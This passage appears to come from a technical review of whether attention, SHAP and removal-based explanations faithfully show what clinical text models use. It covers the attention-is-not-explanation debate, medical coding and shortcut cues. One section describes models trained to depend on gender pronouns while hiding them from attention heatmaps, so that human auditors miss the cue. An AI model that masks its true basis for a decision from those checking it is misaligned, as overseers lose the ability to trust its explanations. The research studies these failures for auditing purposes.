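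The attention scores are low partly because the rationales are 200 tokens long. The human evidence for a code averages roughly 14 tokens, so even a 200-token rationale containing all of it would score only about 13 or 14. With 50 tokens per code, on the 50 most common codes, a version of PLM-ICD still scored far below Gemini (8.1 against 29.4). Li and colleagues describe PLM-ICD's highlights in one note as randomly distributed, but overall the attention rationales did better than chance. They included between 22% and 37% of the human evidence, while 200 random tokens would include about 12%.

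Li and colleagues tested faithfulness only for the attention rationales, by keeping or deleting the highlighted tokens and rerunning the coding model. When they kept only 200 tokens, PLM-ICD's precision fell by about 10% on the 50 most common codes and about 25% on the full set. PLM-ICD could therefore still find most of its codes from text that overlapped very little with the human evidence. A comparison with 200 random tokens would be needed to measure how much attention's selection of tokens contributed to this result. Gemini's rationales were highly plausible, but that can't substitute for a faithfulness test.

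The group also trained a model to find and label passages like the ones Gemini had selected. This model matched whole human-selected passages better than Gemini did (26.5 vs. 18.2), but it was worse at assigning codes than a PLM-ICD model, with an F1 averaged over codes of 53.5 compared with 61.1.

### What "discharge" and "dc" revealed

An implausible explanation can be more informative than a plausible one. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained BioClinicalBERT to predict whether patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery. Their data covered 1,956 hospital stays at one academic medical center, 438 of which ended the day after surgery. They filtered the notes by date to exclude information from after the time of prediction.

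SHAP gave some of its highest scores to "discharge", "dc" and phrases about leaving soon. Staff write things like "anticipate discharge tomorrow" on the day of surgery, so the model could do well by repeating their plan. A bed manager would gain little from such a forecast, because the staff already know the plan.

The date filter may have strengthened this cue. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept the notes from the day of surgery, even though that was the day before discharge. For patients who stayed longer, they removed all notes from the day before discharge onwards. If the longer-stay records included notes from later days, the filter would have removed the ones most likely to contain "home tomorrow".

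The highlight on "dc" is informative because the missing premise is much easier to defend in this case. A medical concept filter would probably have removed the word, a researcher looking for an attractive example would have avoided it, and it doesn't suggest a physiological story. One of the few remaining reasons for its high score is that the model used it. A highlight on "pain controlled" would be much less informative, because many models that don't reason medically would also produce it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives a similar example from medical imaging. If a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information in the background of the image, an explanation that highlights the background will look wrong even though it is faithful.

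However, an odd highlight can also be noise from the attribution method, so it needs a further test. Cho and colleagues masked a word in the training notes if it had a very high SHAP score and was on their list of discharge-related terms. They then retrained the model with the same settings and tested it on unaltered notes:

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.88 | 0.85 |
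| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for discharge, 0 for no discharge), so lower is better. It depends on calibration (how well the probabilities match actual frequencies) and discrimination (how well the model ranks patients). The area under the ROC curve, which measures discrimination, fell, so the Brier score probably improved because calibration did. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the retrained model identified 57 instead of 68, but its false alarms fell from about 43 to 29. A model that used only structured data, such as procedure codes and demographics, outperformed both versions, with an area of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042.

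This experiment doesn't prove that the original model relied on "discharge" and "dc". Cho and colleagues did not mask random words for comparison, so the calibration might have improved whichever words they masked. They acknowledge this, and also that the mask symbol could itself become a cue and that some of the masked language was legitimate clinical planning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the general point that a change in output after an alteration doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. The need for a word to be on a preset list also means that the procedure would have left an unexpected shortcut in place, even one with a very high SHAP score. (Masking is not the only remedy, since developers can also suppress artifact features inside the network.)

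*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, a companion paper by Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), shows why a better Brier score needs checking. It tested four simpler models that combined notes with structured data. After masking, three of the four identified no next-day discharges, yet their Brier scores improved from around 0.10 to between 0.02 and 0.03. The reported precision and recall imply that about 22% of patients went home the next day in the first evaluation and only about 4% in the second, so the scores aren't comparable. A model that gave every patient a 4% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.04 without using the notes.

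### When a plausible highlight is enough

Medical coders can reasonably reply that they check the highlighted passage, not the model. Beckh and colleagues assume that directing a coder to the right part of the document is often enough, so they also count near matches, where the stray highlights are within ten tokens of the marked evidence.

The reply is good when the passage settles the question and the coder reads it. It is weaker when a hurried coder sees "hypertension" highlighted and misses the "no history of" in front of it. Plausibility studies tend to leave out such cases. Beckh and colleagues, like earlier researchers, evaluated explanations only for codes human coders had assigned, because nobody had marked evidence for the model's incorrect codes. A convincing highlight does the most harm beside an incorrect code, and Beckh and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to over-trust.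 Highlights also can't help with a diagnosis the model missed, because the coder never sees a suggestion for it.

If the only goal is to find evidence, it doesn't have to come from the coding model. Gemini's passages matched the human evidence much better than the attention weights did, and a hospital could honestly label them "supporting passages" rather than reasons for the prediction. This would not help with a mortality warning, because no passage in the note can confirm it.

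## The argument that attention is not explanation

The best-known attack on attention heatmaps is a version of the unfaithfulness objection. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, named two things that ought to be true of attention weights if they explain a model's predictions, and tested both:

- **The correlation premise.** Words with high attention weights should also get high scores from other measures of importance, such as gradients and deletion.
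- **The alternatives premise.** Putting different weights on the same note should change the prediction. If it doesn't, a heatmap of the different weights has as good a claim to be the explanation.

They used film reviews, news articles, tweets, question answering and two tasks built from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. One was to predict whether a summary had the ICD-9 code for diabetes, and the other was to tell acute from chronic anemia. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads the text one token at a time in both directions, so the vector at any position can contain information from the whole note. A single attention step then averages the vectors, as in the toy note. For comparison, they trained a simple model that computes each token's vector from that token alone.

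Jain and Wallace concluded that neither premise held consistently for the recurrent model. The evidence on the two premises differs greatly in quality, as do the replies.

### Agreement with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items. It takes every pair of tokens in a note and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If *C* pairs are in the same order, *D* pairs are in opposite orders and the note has *n* tokens, then

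*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%.

They compared the attention ranking with two others. The gradient ranking uses the size of gradient × input, calculated with the attention weights held constant. The deletion ranking uses the size of each word's deletion score. These are the mean values of tau on the MIMIC tasks:

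| Task and class | Recurrent model, gradients | Recurrent model, deletion | Simple model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, negative | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, positive | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Anemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Attention and gradients agreed on roughly 70% of word pairs in the recurrent model, compared with 84% to 91% in the simple model. The correlation was statistically significant in every MIMIC note, mostly because the notes are long. Jain and Wallace attribute the weak agreement to the recurrent network, whose vectors mix information from many words.

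Tau is a poor match for how people read heatmaps, though. The average summary in the diabetes data has 1,858 tokens, or about 1.7 million pairs, and only about 1% of these pairs include any of the ten darkest words. Attention could pick out the ten most important words perfectly and still get a low tau, because tau depends almost entirely on the order of the other 1,848.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise, but argue that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion. On nearly every dataset, those two agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Noise also doesn't explain why the simple model did so much better on the same notes. This is a good reply, but they concede that attention might still agree with the other scores about the top few words, and that nobody can say how high tau "should" be before an explanation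 counts as reliable.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace first tested the alternatives premise by randomly shuffling the attention weights across positions while keeping the token vectors fixed. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and took the median change in the output.

In the toy note, the weights are 0.2 for "sepsis", 0.2 for "intubated" and 0.6 for the separator, and the probability of death is 0.73. Shuffling the weights can move the 0.6 to "sepsis", which raises the probability to 0.90, or to "intubated", which raises it to 0.86. The median change is 0.13. In the real data, the median change was much smaller for many texts, even when one word had a very large weight. It was 0.006 for one negative film review.

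They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone. They measured the difference between the original weights *α* and the new weights *α*′ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*α*, *α*′) = ½ Σ *α*ᵢ ln(*α*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *α*′ᵢ ln(*α*′ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is the average of *α*ᵢ and *α*′ᵢ. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of weights are identical and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if they have no words in common. The search looked for several sets of weights at once, all far from the original and from each other, and allowed the predicted probability to change by at most 0.01. For a large share of texts it found weights close to the maximum divergence. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

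A tolerance of 0.01 is loose for very confident predictions. A logit of 6 can fall to about 4.4 before the probability drops by 0.01, so some of the "equivalent" outputs may have quite different logits.

Jain and Wallace call the model's positive predictions on the diabetes task an exception to the rule. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. They suggest that a few words indicate diabetes almost infallibly, and that the prediction collapses if the model stops attending to them. For notes of patients without diabetes, the search easily found alternatives. The exception is important for medical coding because the notes of patients with a coded disease often name the disease.

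In the same positive cases, the mean tau between attention weights and gradients was 0.38, the lowest of the four MIMIC groups. If the attention weights mattered most to the prediction in the group where tau was lowest, tau was probably measuring something else, most likely how similarly attention and gradients ranked words that hardly mattered.

### Why other weights exist

The alternatives follow from simple algebra. In the toy note, the tokens' own logits are 3, 2 and 0, and the total is 1.0. Any other weights that give the same prediction must satisfy two equations:

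*α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ = 1

3*α*₁ + 2*α*₂ + 0*α*₃ = 1

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so we can choose any weight *t* between 0 and 1/3 for "sepsis", give "intubated" (1 − 3*t*)/2, and give the separator (1 + *t*)/2. The original weights correspond to *t* = 0.2. With *t* = 0, the weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the logit is still 1.0 even though "sepsis" gets no attention.

A note with *T* tokens has *T* weights and the same two equations, which leaves *T* − 2 free dimensions. (If every token has the same logit, the second equation adds no constraint and *T* − 1 dimensions are free.) Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the weights can always move at least slightly along each of these dimensions. An average summary in the diabetes data has 1,856 dimensions along which the weights can change without affecting the prediction. Making several predictions from the same weights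 barely reduces this number, because each one removes at most one dimension.

How far the attention weights can move without much change in the prediction depends on the tokens' logits. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, write the model's output as an attention-weighted sum of token logits and plot the prediction that each token's vector would give alone. In their example from a recurrent model trained on film reviews, most tokens, including neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. If the network has copied the same signal into every position, moving weight between positions hardly changes the prediction.

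The algebra also explains the diabetes exception. Suppose the word "diabetes" has a logit of 10, every other token has a logit of −2, and "diabetes" gets half the attention. The total is 4, which gives a probability of 0.98. To keep the probability within 0.01 of that, the weight on "diabetes" has to stay between about 0.46 and 0.57, but the remaining attention can be divided among the other tokens in any way. In a note without the word, every token has a logit of −2, so any weights give the same prediction. This seems right, because a negative prediction depends on something being missing from the note, and highlighting words can't show what is missing.

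### Five predictions from clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on tasks closer to what hospitals want from a risk model. They used MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 acute-care conditions a patient had (phenotyping). They used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip surgery and after knee surgery.

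They also added a new test, which replaces the attention weights with weights from a different model. They trained a logistic regression on word counts, took the absolute value of each word's coefficient (its log-odds), and applied softmax to get weights for the note. They then put these weights into the finished recurrent model in place of its own. The table gives the mean tau between attention and gradients, with a range where the two classes differ, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each version:

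| Task | Tau, recurrent | Tau, simple | AUC without attention | AUC with attention | AUC with log-odds weights | AUC of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip complications | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
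| Phenotyping | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Attention raised the recurrent model's AUC for mortality from 0.74 to 0.83. But the model kept most of this gain when it used weights it had not been trained with, and the log-odds weights could be very different from its own. It is hard to argue that the model predicted death because it attended to particular words if it ranks patients almost as well while attending to others.

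I would not conclude too much from the swap, however. Log-odds weights favour words that predict the outcome, so they aren't arbitrary. The AUC can also stay high while individual predictions change. The drop in AUC was larger for phenotyping, from 0.86 to 0.81. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to mistakes about rare outcomes, fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for mortality and from 0.58 to 0.48 for phenotyping. The slight improvement for knee surgery is based on only 48 patients with complications in the test set.

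Shuffled and adversarial weights left the predictions unchanged in a large majority of cases for every type of encoder, including the simple one. This is expected from the algebra, because the final average works the same way whatever encoder comes before it. It is also a problem for the alternatives premise. In the simple model, attention agrees quite well with gradients and each weight belongs to a single word, yet alternatives still exist, so their existence can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

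Logistic regression on word counts (last column of the table) did about as well as the recurrent model with attention on all five tasks, and its coefficients give the exact effect of each word on the score.

### Are gradients the right standard?

The correlation premise assumes that gradients and deletion are good measures of importance, but Jain and Wallace say they don't regard either as the ground truth. In the toy note, the same attention weights score badly against one measure and well against the other. With the attention weights held constant, gradient × input gives the separator a score of zero, so attention and gradients disagree about both pairs that include it, and tau is −0.67. Deletion gives the separator the largest effect, so attention and deletion agree about both pairs, and tau is +0.67. Attention ties "sepsis" with "intubated", so that pair counts as neither agreement nor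 disagreement.

Deletion also underrates repeated evidence. If a summary mentions diabetes six times, deleting one mention may change almost nothing, while attention may reasonably give weight to all six. Some of the disagreement in the MIMIC results could come from this rather than from a fault in the attention weights. Still, attention agreed weakly with both measures, which have different weaknesses, and a defender of attention also has to explain why it agreed much better in the simple model.

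Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided the problem by testing the weights directly. They set some of a trained model's attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran only the output layer to see whether the predicted class changed. This test is lenient because it checks only whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the output layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They used reviews and Yahoo Answers questions, with five or ten possible classes.

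Attention did reasonably well in tests that removed one item at a time. Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but the change was often tiny. For a model with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, kept the same predicted class after either removal.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In a yes-or-no model like the one in the toy note example, that gradient depends on the token's own logit (3, 2 and 0), which an attention heatmap leaves out. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention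 ranking did. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the attention weight often did slightly better than the gradient alone. In the toy note, this product ranks tokens by their contribution to the logit.

The encoder made a large difference here too. In recurrent models, the decision often didn't change until most of the items were gone. It changed sooner in models whose vectors covered only a few neighbouring words. In models with no encoder, attention was about as good as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and "by no means a fail-safe" one. That conclusion seems fairer than the title *Attention is not Explanation*, and it doesn't depend on tau.

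### Weights that the model did not compute

The main reply is *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). Wiegreffe had co-developed CAML, one of the models that Jain and Wallace cite as examples of models claimed to be interpretable because they use attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing, but they object to the premise about alternative attention distributions.

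One objection is that Jain and Wallace treated the attention weights as separate from the model that computes them. A trained network computes its weights from the note, using parameters it learned along with the rest of the network. The adversarial search ignores those parameters and chooses new weights for each note separately. It shows that the output layer can give nearly the same prediction with other weights, but not that any actual model would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the adversarial weights may be very unlikely under the attention mechanism.

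Their other objection is that a heatmap may be *an* explanation without being the only one. If a note mentions both insulin and a high blood sugar, either could justify the diabetes code. Jain and Wallace answer that a model should then highlight all the plausible reasons, though they accept that others may be satisfied with a sufficient one. I think the objection works for plausibility but not for faithfulness. A doctor who asks what this model used wants to know about the calculation that took place, even if two passages could both support the code.

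To replace the adversarial search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models as adversaries. Each one had to imitate the original model's predictions while making its own attention weights as different as possible, and a setting *λ* controlled how much the difference counted:

loss = TVD(predictions) − *λ* KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

TVD, the total variation distance, is the difference in predicted probability for a yes-or-no task. KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. The original diabetes model had an F1 score of 0.775. An adversary matched that score with an average divergence of 0.41 from the original weights, but when the divergence rose to 0.65, near the maximum of 0.69, F1 fell to 0.690. On anemia, the original scored 0.938. An adversary scored 0.942 at a divergence of 0.48 and 0.895 at 0.67. So real models can have quite different attention,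 but extreme differences lower F1, which the search by hand had not shown. Positive diabetes cases were again the hardest to manipulate.

Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this search is fair. An adversary that has to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to rely on the same patterns and so have similar attention. A model trained freely on the true labels might find attention weights that differ more from the original's.

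Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the learned weights contain useful information. They forced a simple network that sees each word in isolation to use attention weights from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
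| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights were better guides than those the simple network learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on diabetes and film reviews. The diabetes comparison is a little unfair, because at the setting used (*λ* = 0.001) the adversary was already worse at the task, with an F1 of 0.690. On film reviews the adversary still scored 0.905, so its weights worked for its own predictions even though they were poor guides to the words.

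This result supports only the claim that the weights mark words that help predict the label. Someone exploring a dataset could use the weights to find such words. But, as in the coincidence objection, the recurrent model may not have based its predictions on those words, since its vectors may have carried the information elsewhere.

Their simplest check, which any developer could copy, was to retrain each model with all attention weights fixed to be equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia, but by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. If a model does equally well without attention, a heatmap of its attention weights isn't worth drawing. They also retrained the original models with different random seeds, and the weights for negative diabetes cases varied so much that the adversarial results for those cases look less striking.

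### Models trained to hide a cue

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, dealt with the complaint about detached weights in a more worrying way. They trained models to rely on certain words while giving those words almost no attention. The method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = −*λ* log(1 − total attention on the listed words)

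If the listed words receive 90% of the attention, the logarithm contributes 2.3. If they receive 1%, it contributes 0.01.

One task was to identify a person's gender from a Wikipedia biography, which the researchers had labeled using its pronouns. A BERT model without access to the pronouns reached 72.8% accuracy, so accuracy near 100% requires them. Ordinary BERT scored 100%, and the attention head that focused most on the pronouns gave them 99.7% of its attention. After training with the penalty, accuracy was 99.9%, and no head gave the pronouns as much as 0.001% of its attention. The method sometimes failed with weaker models. A recurrent model's accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

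The models could use the pronouns in several ways while giving them little attention. The recurrent network passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring words, and it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly when the researchers set the pronouns' attention to exactly zero after training. A model with no encoder couldn't do this, so it learned larger vectors for the pronouns. In the toy note, a weight of 0.001 on "sepsis" would still contribute 0.6 to the logit if the vector alone gave a logit of 600.

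Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students attention heatmaps from recurrent models that predicted whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician, and that relied partly on gender. With ordinary attention, the students said gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they said this of none, yet still rated the highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention. Highlights from an adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's type also did not reveal the use of gender, but scored only 1.00 because most of the attention fell on a single uninformative word. The study was very small, although the students agreed with each other almost perfectly.

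The experiment shows that a model can depend on a cue that is not highlighted in its heatmap. A mortality model's heatmap that shows nothing on the template headings is therefore not good evidence that the model ignores them. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training hides cues, and few hospital developers will set out to deceive an auditor.

### Attempts to make attention more faithful

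Several later papers accept the criticism of recurrent models and try to fix the cause. Tutek and Šnajder argue that ordinary training does nothing to keep the vector at each position describing the word there. They separately tested penalizing the distance between each word's input vector and its encoded vector, and training the network to fill in hidden words as a second task. Both methods made the models more sensitive to their attention weights. On film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary model's F1 score by 13.4 points (from 88.3) and the distance-penalized model's by 43.3 points (from 87.1).

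Tutek and Šnajder's anemia results also qualify the original argument. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary model's F1 by 22.4 points, and replacing them with equal weights lowered it by 21.6. When Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a model with equal weights, F1 was only about 4 points lower. A model can evidently do the task without learned attention, but one that has learned to use its weights can still depend on them heavily. On the diabetes task, every change Tutek and Šnajder made to the weights reduced F1 to zero.

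*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports a similar effect in two modified recurrent networks. Shuffling the attention weights changed their outputs significantly, while an ordinary LSTM's outputs stayed similar. This sensitivity rules out many rival heatmaps, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining one shows which words the model used. Tutek and Šnajder warn that their method is "by no means foolproof".

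Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, defend attention by a different standard. They grouped token vectors by attention rank across a dataset (all the top-ranked vectors together, then all the second-ranked, and so on) and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output (their mutual information). For recurrent models with additive attention, the rankings by attention and by mutual information had an average weighted tau of 0.92. For dot-product attention, the average across all the encoders they tried was 0.45.

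Wen and colleagues then trained adversaries using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method and found that tau fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. They take this as a sign that attention is robust, but the opposite reading seems at least as good. The diabetes adversary's weights diverged from the original's by 0.46, yet both sets did almost equally well on the test, so we can't use it to decide which heatmap to believe. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied the vectors entering the attention step and haven't connected these to the words of the input.

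### From recurrent networks to transformers

Nearly all of these experiments used small recurrent or convolutional networks from before 2020, while most current clinical models are transformers. The exception is Pruthi and colleagues, who used BERT models but altered them to stop the listed words from exchanging information with the rest of the text.

The algebra applies unchanged to a transformer that ends with attention pooling, such as the coding model PLM-ICD. Each code has its own weights and logit, so each code's heatmap has *T* − 2 free dimensions. The algebra doesn't apply directly to a model like ClinicalBERT, which has no final weighted average and whose self-attention weights feed into further layers. The problem of mixed vectors applies to both kinds of transformer, and probably more strongly than to the recurrent models, because every transformer layer mixes the tokens again.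 The consistent finding that attention is more trustworthy with simpler encoders is therefore a reason to doubt heatmaps from deep ones.

More recent work on clinical transformers hasn't settled whether attention shows what the model uses. Ngo and colleagues did not test their 2025 attention maps for faithfulness. In Li and colleagues' 2026 test, PLM-ICD kept most of its precision when it received only its most-attended tokens, but there was no comparison with random tokens, so it is unknown how much selecting tokens by attention contributed to that result.

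## Testing faithfulness by removing evidence

Removal tests, the usual way to measure faithfulness, delete or mask part of the input and measure the change in the prediction. Li and colleagues used one when they ran PLM-ICD on only its most-attended tokens. These tests don't require anyone to mark evidence in the note, so researchers can use them even where a plausibility score is impossible. For example, *From Documents to Spans* (2026) describes an automated search of MIMIC-IV discharge summaries that found no supporting passage for 20.6% of code assignments. Researchers have no known evidence to compare with an explanation for one of these codes, but they can still delete the highlighted words and rerun the model.

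### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted tokens. Then:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

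sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction's probability when we remove the highlighted tokens, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those tokens. A low score is good because it means the highlighted tokens are enough to reproduce the prediction.

In the toy note, the probability of death is 0.731. These are the scores for highlighting each token:

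| Highlighted token | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.924 | −0.193 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| "sepsis" | 0.622 | 0.109 | 0.953 | −0.222 |
| "intubated" | 0.679 | 0.052 | 0.881 | −0.150 |

The separator gets most of the attention, but removing it makes the model more confident, so its comprehensiveness score is negative. DeYoung and colleagues call such a score counterintuitive if the highlighted text was the reason for the prediction. "Sepsis" does well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its sufficiency score is negative because the model gives a higher probability for the word alone than for the whole note, where the separator takes up most of the attention.

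The negative score means that the separator was not evidence *for* the prediction, although most readers would interpret a dark highlight as a sign that it was. The separator could still have been important.

### The area over the perturbation curve

Most methods score every token, so someone has to decide how many tokens count as highlighted. One way to avoid choosing a single number is to remove the tokens one by one, starting with the highest score, and plot the probability after each removal. The average fall is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a text of *N* tokens:

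AOPC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without the top *i* tokens)]

DeYoung and colleagues save computing time by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens instead of every possible number.

Suppose again that the empty toy note has a logit of 0. Removing "sepsis", then "intubated", then the separator gives cumulative falls in the logit of 0.109, 0.231 and 0.231, so the AOPC is 0.190. Attention ranks the separator first and the two words equal second. If we break the tie by removing "sepsis" before "intubated", the cumulative falls are −0.193, −0.150 and 0.231, and the AOPC is −0.037.

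Attention had lower comprehensiveness than both gradients and LIME on all seven ERASER datasets. The most medical of these uses articles about randomized trials, and the model must say whether a treatment significantly increased or decreased an outcome. On this dataset, attention matched the human-marked evidence far better than the other methods, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.506. Random scores got 0.014, and gradients and LIME did about as badly. Yet attention's comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random, while gradients scored 0.046. The model was poor at this task, so none of the methods had much to explain, but the result is a clear case of plausible highlights whose removal barely changed the output.

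LIME had the best comprehensiveness on the other six datasets. This comparison favours LIME somewhat, because LIME also works by removing words.

### Edin and colleagues' test on medical coding

Most papers on explainable medical coding had relied on attention weights, but Edin and colleagues found none that had tested whether the explanations were faithful. They tested this on MDACE, using 302 MIMIC-III discharge summaries in which annotators had marked evidence for the ICD-9 codes. They used 181 summaries for training, 60 for choosing settings and 61 for testing. Their model was a version of PLM-ICD with a more stable form of per-code attention, and they trained each variant ten times.

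They noticed that attention and gradient × input often disagreed about which tokens were important but rarely made the same mistakes. Their new method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two:

score of token *i* for code *j* = *A*ⱼᵢ · ‖*x*ᵢ ⊙ ∂*f*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ‖

*A*ⱼᵢ is the token's attention weight for the code, *x*ᵢ is the token's input vector, and *f*ⱼ is the model's output for the code. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the double bars give the length of the result. A token ranks near the top only if its attention weight and this length are both reasonably high.

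The length of a vector is never negative, so AttInGrad can't show whether a token counted for or against a code. It might also still score the separator highest in the toy note. If we replace the lengths with the absolute values of the earlier gradient × input scores (0.6, 0.4 and 0.66), AttInGrad gives 0.12 to "sepsis", 0.08 to "intubated" and 0.40 to the separator.

Edin and colleagues changed the ERASER measures in three ways. They divided each drop in probability by the original probability, counted any rise as zero, and looked only at the 100 highest-ranked tokens. They masked these tokens to measure comprehensiveness and all the others to measure sufficiency. Counting rises as zero makes the test more lenient. The separator in the toy note would score 0 instead of −0.193, the same as a token with no effect.

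These are the results for the model with ordinary training. Plausibility is the F1 score (out of 100) for overlap with the human evidence.

| Method | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Attention × its own gradient | 34.8 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
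| Gradient × input | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

(DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a baseline input.)

AttInGrad was the most plausible method and had the highest comprehensiveness, though its lead over attention on that measure was no larger than the variation between training runs. The gradient methods had better sufficiency. Whether attention or gradients appear more faithful therefore depends on which of these two faithfulness measures a paper reports. LIME and SHAP took about 45 minutes per note on a powerful graphics processor, so Edin and colleagues tested only their plausibility, on a single trained model. LIME scored 36.1 and SHAP 21.5, against 39.9 for AttInGrad.

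Attention rollout matched almost none of the human evidence, but masking its top tokens still lowered the probability by an average of 39%, compared with 3% for random tokens. Its highlights therefore included something the model used, even though a coder would dismiss them.

Attention did poorly partly because of tokens without letters or digits, such as brackets and line breaks. These made up 32.2% of the tokens in the test notes but 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. In training runs where more of attention's top five tokens were of this kind, its plausibility and comprehensiveness were both lower. Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information from other words at these positions, as in the second version of the toy note. Masking a bracket in the input would not remove that information, because it came from another word, such as "sepsis".

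When they set the scores of all such tokens to zero, attention's plausibility rose from 36.5 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4. So most of AttInGrad's advantage in plausibility seems to come from giving less weight to punctuation. They didn't report the filter's effect on faithfulness.

A comprehensiveness of 0.86 is good evidence that the highlighted tokens, taken together, influenced the model's output on these notes, but it doesn't show that the model used them correctly or that its medical reasoning was sound. If a model assigns the hypertension code because of the phrase "no history of hypertension", masking "hypertension" will probably lower the code's probability, and the highlight will pass the test even though the code is wrong. A highlighted template heading will also pass if the model uses it as a shortcut.

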